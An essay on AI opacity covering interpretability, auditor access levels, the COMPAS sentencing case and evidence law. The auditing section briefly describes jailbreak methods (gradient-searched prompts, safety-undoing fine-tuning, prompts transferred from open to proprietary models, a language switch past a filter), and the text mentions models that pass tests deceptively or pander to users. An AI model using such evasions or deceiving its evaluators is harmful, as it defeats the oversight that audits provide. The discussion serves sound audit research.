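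Guidotti and colleagues count four things as opening a black box: building such an imitation of the whole model, explaining a single output, showing how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, and training a readable model on the original data. An observer with query access can try the first three, and the fourth replaces the box rather than opening it. A paper can therefore report that its method opens the black box even if nobody has examined the model's weights.

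### Why the same reading fails for a language model

The counting network was easy to explain because its inputs had clear meanings, each hidden unit did one job and there were only four cases to describe. In a language model, the first layer receives long lists of numbers that stand for pieces of words. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and its contribution to an answer depends on thousands of other units. The number of weights is a smaller difficulty, because a computer can read them quickly, although a person reading one per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to get through a billion.

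Two files that look different can also contain the same network. Swapping h1 and h2, together with their weights, changes the order of the numbers in the file but not the outputs. Ten hidden units can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, so most of what a reader sees in such a file depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

The rule "exactly one input is 1" also sums up everything the counting network does with 0s and 1s. Nobody has a comparable summary of a large language model, and perhaps none exists that a person could remember. Someone with MiMo's weights has every part of the model but no such summary. Sokol and Flach cite the vision scientist David Marr, who wrote that people can't understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because they need aerodynamics to make sense of the feathers' shape.

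Sokol and Flach's spectrum of understanding uses two measures from Todd Kulesza and colleagues. Understanding is complete if it applies generally, and sound if it describes a particular event accurately without oversimplifying. "The model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far" applies to every answer but doesn't explain any particular one. A printout of every multiplication behind one answer is accurate but of little use for understanding the next. Having the weights allows someone to start working towards better explanations than these, but doesn't provide them.

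### How the weights got their values

Even a person who could follow every step from question to answer might not know how training produced the weights. Anders Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs, and training-opaque if they can't say how its parameters resulted from the training data.

Søgaard tests which properties cause each kind of opacity by adding one property to a model that people can read and asking whether they can still read it. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. A person can follow a tree with five rules but not one with a million, so size alone can make a model inference-opaque. A table of how often each of a million words occurs in spam is also too long for anyone to keep in mind, but a clerk can check any entry by counting, so size alone doesn't make a model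 training-opaque.

Neural networks get their weights through repeated adjustment during training rather than by counting. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that training behaves like the complex systems that natural scientists study. They give three reasons why training is hard to understand: small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, each adjustment depends on the weights that earlier adjustments produced, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data.

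The small network can show how much the starting point matters. Suppose training begins with

h2 = max(0, −x1 − x2 − 1).

For inputs of 0 and 1, the sum inside the brackets is always negative, so h2 is always 0. Ordinary training adjusts a weight only if a slight change to it would affect the error. No slight change to the weights around h2 would, so training never adjusts them. This leaves one working hidden unit, which can't produce the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0. With better starting weights, training could find the counting network or the comparing one.

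Stein and Raidl stress that a network's designers may not understand how it learned, even with full access to the process. They think some of this opacity may be impossible to remove, because a procedure without these three properties would no longer learn the way neural networks do. That seems right about the procedure as a whole, but people can still explain particular episodes, such as the unit that never moved.

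Someone who has only a model's final weights has less information than its designers, because she lacks the starting weights, the training data and the intermediate steps of training. A developer can publish these too, but a release of weights doesn't necessarily include them.

### What an auditor can do with each grade of access

These distinctions have practical consequences for anyone who has to check a model on behalf of others. An AI audit is a structured evaluation meant to identify risks. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly received query access, as far as the public knew. The paper compares this with four other kinds of access:

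| Access | What the auditor receives | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Run test questions and try to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Use that information to guide her attempts |
| De facto white-box | An interface for running any procedure on the model without copying its weights | Examine activations, use gradients and train the model further |
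| White-box | The model itself, including the weights | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, results of internal tests | Check how the developer built and tested the model |

An auditor can have outside-the-box access along with any of the other kinds of access. For example, an auditor of GPT-6 Astra could have the company's internal test results without the weights. An auditor of MiMo-V2.6-Pro has the weights but may not have internal test results.

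Auditors can't learn everything about a model by querying it because there are too many possible inputs. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten tokens long. As with Ashby's and Moore's machines, no finite set of tests can guarantee how the model would respond to untested inputs unless the auditors make further assumptions. They have to choose inputs that seem relevant, and someone who hid a fault on purpose would try to make it appear only on inputs they wouldn't test.

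An auditor with only query access also cannot study the parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The refusal may come from the language model, or from a filter that blocked the question before it reached the model. If the filter checks only for certain English words, a question in Welsh might get through. An auditor who could test the model without the filter would know how much the refusals depend on the filter.

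Gradients make the search for faults much faster. A gradient measures how much the output changes relative to a small change in one input. In the counting network with both inputs at 1, raising either input lowers the output by the same amount, so both gradients are −1. An auditor with query access can estimate the first gradient by submitting 1.01 and 1. The output falls from 0 to −0.01, and −0.01/0.01 = −1. But she needs an extra query for each input, so a picture described by a million numbers would take a million extra queries. With the weights, a computer can calculate every gradient in a single backward pass through the network. According to Casper and colleagues, many attacks that need only query access are inefficient versions of methods that use the weights.

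Text is harder to adjust gradually because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. Researchers instead use gradients to decide which substitutions to try. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

Casper and colleagues also explain how an auditor could test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. For example, a model might answer differently when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With query access, the auditor can compare the answers, and if they look the same, she has some evidence that the model is not sycophantic in this way. With white-box access, she can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations, the values its internal units take while it processes the conversation. If no classifier can do so, the activations probably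 don't contain that information for the model to use. This would be stronger evidence than similar answers, although a better classifier might still detect the user's politics.

An auditor may also train the model a little further to see whether dangerous abilities come back. Developers try to remove harmful abilities before releasing a model, but several groups of researchers have almost entirely undone such safety measures by training models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor needs to know whether this can be done to any model whose weights might leak. If the weights are published, anyone can retrain the model this way, including people who want the harmful abilities.

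Publishing one model's weights can make other models easier to attack, including those whose weights are withheld. Researchers have used the weights of open models to find prompts that defeat those models' safeguards, then submitted the same prompts to proprietary models. This method produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Withholding a model's weights therefore makes attacks on it harder but doesn't prevent them.

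### Is query access enough?

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its planned AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The online form that rejected 42-year-olds is a simple counterexample, because the error was plain in the code. Google's claim is more plausible for neural networks, where reading the source code reveals little about behaviour, but this limitation is a reason to ask for the weights as well.

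*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box audits. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system, the results reflect how it would behave in practice, and an auditor can easily repeat them. The method works for any kind of model. A document describing the training process has none of these advantages, because the developer may have built something different. The paper concludes that query access is the minimum an auditor needs, but leaves open when she needs more.

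The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, because Casper and colleagues want more access in addition to querying. An auditor who studies only the weights could also miss problems with the filters and instructions added when a model is deployed. This matters particularly for a model like MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which different companies can run with different safeguards.

Developers worry that white-box audits will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through an interface that runs their procedures without releasing the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

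### What researchers can read so far

White-box access is useful only if somebody can interpret what they find. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which contains one of the clearest recent results, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual units in the model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a second network to re-express the model's activations in terms of about 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or a grammatical form.

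The researchers then asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. While it did so, a group of features related to Texas and another related to naming capitals were active. This suggested that the model worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, instead of using a stored direct connection between the two cities.

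The Texas features might have been active without affecting the answer. To check, the researchers suppressed them and switched on features related to California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. The sentence still mentioned Dallas, so the change in features must have caused the new answer.

In another case, the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. In Miller's terms, this was a justification and not an explanation. An auditor with only query access would have had little reason to doubt the model's account.

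These results concern a model whose weights Anthropic withholds. Outsiders with only query access could not have run the experiments, so the people who understood this model were those with access to its weights. The owner of a withheld model may understand it better than anyone understands a published model, if the owner has studied it more.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The successful examples are also short, while a model may write thousands of words when working on a difficult problem.

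*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes other limits of the field in 2026. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. By mid-2024, researchers could apply them to models with billions of parameters. But some of the features they find are never active, and some are duplicates. A second run with a different random start can also produce different features, which makes it hard to argue that either run has found the model's own concepts.

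Researchers can also find information that a model doesn't use. Suppose the counting network had a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1), whose connection to the output had a weight of 0. A classifier could read x1 perfectly from h3, but h3 would not affect any answer. Similarly, an auditor who finds a user's politics in a model's activations hasn't yet shown that the model tailors its answers to suit those politics. To show that, she has to change those activations and see whether the answers change, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas.

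The survey leaves open whether current methods can detect failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only during testing. It also warns that an incomplete or mistaken interpretation can give people false confidence. For now, researchers can sometimes use interpretability to establish how a model produced a particular answer, but they can't use it to certify that a model has no dangerous behaviour.

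### Krishnan: which problem?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that there is a single black box problem. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that the problem is badly defined. As Wetzel and colleagues summarise her view, terms like "interpretability" are imprecise and don't clearly identify the issues people have with machine learning. She added that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as avoiding discrimination. People who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem may overlook other ways to reach that end. A bank that wants to know whether its software treats women unfairly could begin by comparing its decisions about men and women with similar finances.

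The definitions at the start of this section support her first point, since they apply the same term to a secret sum and a published network with billions of weights. Wetzel and colleagues reply that researchers can interpret even complex neural networks in various respects. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about vagueness. A better reply is to state exactly what one wants to know. For example, "Would the model still answer Austin if we suppressed the Texas features?" and "How often does this simple rule match the network?" are precise, testable questions.

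Krishnan's second point is right for many purposes, but some goals are hard to achieve without looking inside the system. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is still biased. Developers who know the tests can also adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault. The bank's system might therefore look fair in the comparison but treat a new kind of applicant unfairly.

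### Kroll: who chose this?

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that talk of black boxes makes it too easy for people to avoid responsibility. Somebody built the system for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use. Others can examine the goals, the design and the reasons for that decision, and they can test the system's inputs, outputs and effects. If they can't, those who control the system have chosen not to make this possible. In his view, inscrutability therefore comes from power rather than technical complexity. Aircraft also contain very complex systems, yet their makers give strong guarantees of safety.

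Kroll's example is a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. Kroll thinks a careful lender would discover this during validation and reject the model. He would call the use of an inadequate model malpractice by the lender, rather than an unforeseeable result of a mysterious algorithm.

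Kroll's argument is persuasive about responsibility. A company can't excuse harm by saying that nobody understands neural networks, because it chose to use one. The argument also fits the secrecy around GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI decides who sees the weights. Most of what Kroll wants to examine is what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information, which a company can provide whether or not anyone can interpret the weights.

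He is less convincing when he calls the barrier to understanding "illusory". He concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand, but considers this a choice too, perhaps one made out of laziness. A lender using a credit model with twenty inputs may well have had a readable alternative. But Guidotti and colleagues point out that recognised interpretable models, such as decision trees and short lists of rules, can't work directly with text. Xiaomi could have decided not to build MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but it could not have released an equally capable model that people could read as they can the counting network.

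Kroll's approach also depends on a system having a definite purpose. An aircraft's controls have one, so engineers can say in advance what must always happen when a pilot moves them. A general-purpose language model may write a poem for one user and a contract for the next, and its developer can't test it for every use. A company that adopts the model for a narrower task can set requirements for that task and test whether the model meets them. A bank that wants to use MiMo-V2.6-Pro to sort customers' letters can state how often urgent complaints must reach a person, test the model on thousands of old letters and reject it if it missorts too many, all without knowing what any of the weights do.

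## A secret risk score in a criminal sentence

The bank that sorts letters with MiMo-V2.6-Pro can test the model as often as it likes before relying on it. Eric Loomis, a defendant in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, could not test the computer program that rated him a high risk to the public. He could see only one set of answers and the scores the program produced from them, which in Ashby's terms is a protocol with a single entry. The maker would not disclose how the program calculated the scores.

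In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider such scores when sentencing people. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016).

### Two guilty pleas and eleven years

The State believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the court would dismiss the other three charges but "read them in", which lets a judge consider them when choosing a sentence within the maximum for the first two.

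That maximum was seventeen and a half years. The judge gave Loomis four years for fleeing and seven for taking the vehicle, to be served one after the other. Of the eleven years, Loomis would spend six in confinement and five under supervision.

Before sentencing, the judge ordered a report on Loomis's background, which came with a COMPAS risk assessment. COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe designed it to help prison and probation staff decide where to place offenders, how to supervise them and what treatment to offer. The assessment draws on the offender's criminal file and an interview.

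The risk part of the assessment is a bar chart that scores a defendant from one to ten on three risks: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under earlier supervision and the risk assessment, which he said suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending.

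### What Loomis could check

Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis could not tell whether the scores were accurate.

He relied on two earlier cases. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that a judge had imposed partly because of information in a report that the defence never saw. A Wisconsin court later applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties.

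Bradley called the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions and their answers, such as how many times police had arrested Loomis (12) and how many times he had gone back into custody while on parole (at least five). Loomis could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts about him showed the scores were mistaken.

This reply covers the inputs and the outputs but not the step between them. If the true number of arrests was 11, Loomis could have had the answer corrected, but he could not have found out whether, or by how much, the correction should lower his score. If the program had a fault like the one that made the online form reject 42-year-olds, checking the answers would not have revealed it.

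The sentencing judge was in much the same position. A psychologist who testified for Loomis said that the court did not know how COMPAS compared him with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined Bradley's opinion but also wrote her own, reported that the Supreme Court repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief about the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

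### A dispute about gender

Loomis's other two arguments were that COMPAS scored him as a member of a group, when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that it improperly took his gender into account.

The court accepted that the scores are based on groups. COMPAS can identify a group of high-risk offenders, much as an insurer can identify a group of risky drivers, but it can't predict which members of the group will offend. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court held that a judge can still tailor the sentence to the individual by weighing the score with everything else.

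The clearest effect of the secrecy was that nobody in court could say how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the State thought it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender.

These two methods can change a man's score in opposite directions. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers, which earn each of them 30 points. If the program adds 5 points for being male, his score is higher than hers. If it instead ranks each of them within their own gender, and men usually have more points than women, 30 points might exceed the totals of 60% of men and 80% of women. On a scale of ten equal groups, he would then be in the seventh and she in the ninth.

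Bradley did not determine which method COMPAS used. She reasoned that because men reoffend more often on average, a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women. She also concluded that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his gender. The difference in reoffending rates is a good reason for a well-designed tool to consider gender in some way, but a weaker reason to trust a particular tool whose method the court didn't know.

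### The holding and the written warnings

The court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

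Any background report that includes a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits in writing, and should also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked its ownership of COMPAS to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or determines scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk;
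- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet checked it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply together. When a defendant will get either probation or prison, deciding whether he can live safely in the community comes close to deciding whether to imprison him. A judge may use the score to help make the first decision but may not let it determine the second. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the distinction in a separate opinion, writing that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

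The warnings have a different weakness. A judge learns from them to be careful with the score, but not whether it is more likely to be too high or too low for the person in court, and so has no way of knowing in which direction to correct it.

Loomis lost partly because of what the sentencing judge said afterwards. At a later hearing, the judge explained that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. Bradley concluded that he had given it "little or no weight", although he had mentioned it twice at sentencing. The ruling therefore leaves open what should happen when a secret score does make the difference. The company's own account, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, says in its title that the court affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. (The Northpointe products now carry the equivant name.)

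### How simple a rival can be

Loomis could not see the formula because its owner had a legal right to keep it secret. That made COMPAS a black box to him, however simple or complicated the formula was. It may not have needed to be complicated. In a footnote to her opinion, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which a model using only four facts about each person (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

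Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) made a similar comparison in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. About 45% did, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time.

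Dressel and Farid fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. It was right in 66.6% of cases when given seven facts about each defendant, and in 66.8% when given only age and the number of previous convictions. They also showed short descriptions of 1,000 of the defendants to people with no particular expertise, recruited online. The majority answers of this group were right 67% of the time.

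A formula of this type fits on one line. With invented weights, it might be

s = 1 − 0.05 × age + 0.2 × convictions

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

For a 25-year-old with four convictions, s is 0.55 and the probability is 63%. If the court's records are wrong and he has only two convictions, the probability falls to 54% and the formula still predicts a new charge. If he has only one, the probability falls to 49% and the prediction changes. A defendant could work this out with a pocket calculator and tell the judge that the error matters, but Loomis could not do the same calculation for his 12 arrests.

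Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues (2018) dispensed even with the arithmetic. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* describes an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules and can prove that no other list built from the same conditions strikes a better balance between accuracy and length. From the Broward County data, it produced this list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
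2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on these data. Loomis had 12 arrests, so he would probably have met the third condition. He would have received the same unfavorable result as he did from COMPAS, but he would have known the reason and could have disputed it.

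### What the rivals leave unknown

None of these studies shows how COMPAS works. The T and the triangle had identical outputs and different insides, but a rule list and COMPAS may differ even in their outputs. If two models each make correct predictions for 65 out of 100 people and are never wrong about the same person, they disagree about 70 people. A defendant therefore cannot use a rule list to find out why COMPAS gave him an eight.

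The studies also can't show how complicated COMPAS is. Dressel and Farid described it as using up to 137 pieces of information. The company replied that most of these concern an offender's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs. If so, the secret formula may be quite short, but outsiders can't check the company's claim.

The comparison is also limited as a test of rivals. The records come from one county, and they show whom the police arrested or charged, not who committed a crime. A simple formula fitted to such records can reproduce any bias in policing. Publishing the formula would make the bias easier to find but not remove it.

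The studies show that a simple, public formula can predict about as accurately as COMPAS. This is the strongest objection to the arrangement in *Loomis*, because the State could have used a formula that the defendant was able to read and given up little accuracy, if any.

A court needs to know more than how well the score works in general, because the right to accurate information is meant to let a defendant find mistakes in his own score. Researchers can measure general accuracy without the formula, by comparing scores with what people later did. A Californian study from 2010 found that COMPAS's general risk scale reached 0.70 on a standard measure, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but that its violence scale scored lower. Such studies help a state decide whether to buy the program, but they don't help a particular defendant check his score.

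### Teachers in Houston and DNA in New Jersey

Other American courts have been less willing to accept a secret calculation. In 2017 a federal court in Texas ruled on a claim by Houston's teachers' union. The school district rated teachers with a statistical program that compared their pupils' progress in tests with predicted progress, and the district could dismiss teachers who scored low. SAS Institute, the company that had sued World Programming, supplied the program and kept its calculations secret.

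The district didn't check the scores itself. The teachers' expert had more access to the program than any individual teacher would get, but still could not verify a single score. A teacher could also lose her job because of someone else's data, since correcting one score meant rerunning the whole analysis and might change everyone else's results. For that reason, the district had told teachers that it would not correct a score promptly.

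Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and he allowed their due-process claim to go to trial. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body violates due process by basing important decisions on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

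This approach answers the usual defence of secrecy, because any right a company may have to keep its formula secret doesn't entitle a government to use that formula against people. The two cases differ, since the district could dismiss a teacher over her score, while the court in *Loomis* believed the judge would have passed the same sentence without the risk score.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court went further and ordered access. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. Their evidence included DNA from several people mixed together, which analysts could not separate by traditional methods. A program called TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio,

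LR = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data if he did not).

A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it isn't. A jury can't tell from the number alone whether a programming error has made it ten thousand times too large.

The defence asked to read the source code. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, would let an expert inspect it only under strict conditions, including a million-dollar liability if the code leaked. It also pointed out that the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take one person eight and a half years to review at ten lines an hour. The court ordered access under a protective order, which lets the defence's experts study the code but forbids them to share it. One of its reasons was that outsiders had found errors in the code of other DNA programs.

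The estimate of eight and a half years reflects how hard 170,000 lines of code are to understand, a problem that would remain even if the court ordered the code disclosed. But experts don't have to read every line to find a fault, just as a tester doesn't have to try every age. They can start with the parts that matter most to the disputed result.

### Rule 707

*Pickett* concerned evidence for a trial, where a judge can exclude unreliable expert testimony. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. It is less clear what happens when a party offers a computer's conclusion without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works.

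The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to deal with this. Under the proposal, machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet the standards of Rule 702. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

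Some commentators thought the rule was too broad and might make it harder to use ordinary location data or surveillance footage. Others feared that only rich parties could pay for the necessary experts. Critics also worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the existing rules already allow this.

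The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026, and its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out the new text in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

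The draft explanatory note separates two problems that the term "black box" tends to combine: lack of access to a system and lack of understanding of how it works. Under the note, judges should consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can examine the system, for example through research licences. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering it has not shown the method to be reliable. That party can still succeed if an expert explains how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. COMPAS would have trouble meeting the error-rate condition, since it was wrong for a third of the defendants in Broward County.

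The note attributes unexplainable results to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". This description of a neural network is misleading, because developers choose the training procedure that adjusts the network's weights. The draft's definition of artificial intelligence is a bigger practical problem, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. A computer running the four-line rule list would qualify. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

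The rule is not in force and may never be. Furman reported that his committee would not publish the new draft for comment until experts had examined it, and in June the committee that oversees his sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

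Rule 707 would not help someone in Loomis's position even if it were adopted, because it would apply to trials in federal courts, and Loomis objected to a score used at sentencing in a state court. He had argued that COMPAS would fail the usual test for scientific evidence. Bradley replied that the court didn't need to consider this because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

### Pasquale's recorder and mystery

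Legal writers have given "black box" at least two meanings that would classify COMPAS differently. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, points out in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that the term can mean a recording device, like the ones in aircraft, or a system with mysterious workings. He means both, since companies and governments record more and more about people, who have little idea where the information goes or what it leads to.

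Both of Pasquale's meanings of "black box", a recorder and a system with hidden workings, fit COMPAS. The assessment contained a record of Loomis's arrests, paroles and probation, and a secret calculation turned that record into three bars on a chart. COMPAS differs in one respect from an aircraft's recorder, which investigators open after a crash to find out what went wrong.

Pasquale also distinguishes three ways of keeping a black box closed. A firm can put information behind a physical or technical barrier, such as a lock or a password. It can rely on a legal duty of confidentiality. Or it can obfuscate, for instance by answering a request for documents with far more paper than anyone can read. Trade secrecy, as in *Loomis*, is mainly a legal method. Because Pasquale's subject is power over information, his definition depends little on whether the hidden formula is hard to understand.

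### Bathaee's strong and weak boxes

Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer, writes about systems that would remain mysterious even if their owners disclosed everything. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), he defines the black box problem as an inability to fully understand how an AI makes decisions and to predict what it will decide. He divides such systems into two kinds.

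With a strong black box, humans cannot determine how the AI reached a decision, which information was decisive, or how the variables rank in importance, even by analysing the outputs afterwards. A weak black box is also opaque, but people can probe it to rank the variables roughly and make limited predictions about what it will do.

If COMPAS is a weighted sum of six inputs, it is neither kind, because anyone with the formula could follow it. It would still be a black box in Pasquale's sense. Rudin's definition covers COMPAS whether or not its formula is this simple, because it includes proprietary models as well as incomprehensible ones.

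Bathaee argues that black-box AI defeats two kinds of legal test. The first concerns intent. Many laws apply only to people who meant to do something, or who acted for a forbidden reason. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders that he intends to cancel, to give other traders a false idea of demand. A prosecutor can look for messages that reveal his plan. If the trader wrote a program to do the trading, its code may reveal the plan instead.

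Suppose the trader instead trains a neural network and tells it only to maximise profit, which is a legal instruction. The network learns to spoof by placing large orders and cancelling them. The trader never told it to do this and may not know that it does, and nobody can read a purpose in the network's weights. A law that requires intent then cannot be applied, even though the market suffers the same harm as before.

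The second kind of test concerns causation. Courts often limit liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Bathaee argues that a developer who can't predict what her network will do can say she could not have foreseen the harm. In other cases a court has to know what somebody relied on. An investor who sues a company for lying usually has to show that the lie influenced the decision to buy. If an AI chose the shares after processing thousands of pieces of information, the investor may be unable to show that the lie made any difference.

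Bathaee proposes a sliding scale rather than always holding AI users liable. Courts would relax the tests of intent and causation as a system becomes less transparent and operates with less human supervision. He fears that strict liability would discourage small firms from developing AI, and he doubts that transparency rules can work if the technology does not permit transparency.

### Running the decision again

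His argument about reliance underestimates what people can learn by experiment. An expert can often come close to rerunning an AI's purchase without the false statement, which a court can't do with a human investor. She loads the saved version of the system, gives it the same information without the lie and sees whether it still buys the shares. Pomerleau learned about the grass in a similar way, without reading any weights.

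Such a test can mislead if the company told two lies and either was enough to persuade the AI. Removing one at a time would then change nothing, so the expert also has to try removing both together. The system may also make random choices, so she may have to run it many times and compare how often it buys with and without the lies. Both problems are manageable, and courts already face the first with human decisions. A system that an expert can run repeatedly is probably not a strong black box in Bathaee's sense, because changing the inputs will nearly always show something about which of them matter.

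The expert needs the saved system and a record of its inputs. If the owner refuses to hand them over or has deleted them, the problem is secrecy or poor record-keeping, which a court can address with an order like the one in *Pickett*.

Foreseeability is also less of a problem than Bathaee suggests. Courts generally ask whether a person could have foreseen the type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A developer who rewards a trading program only for profit can foresee that it may find illegal ways to make money, even if she can't predict which ones.

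Bathaee's point about intent is harder to answer. Running the network again may show that it cancels its large orders whenever prices move, but that doesn't show that the trader planned this, and perhaps he didn't. If he knew about the cancellations and let them continue, that is ordinary evidence against him. If he never checked, he may have been reckless or negligent, and Kroll would say that he chose to use a system he had not tested properly. An offence that requires intent would still not cover him, so legislators who want to punish such carelessness would have to make it a separate offence.

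## An automated credit check in European law

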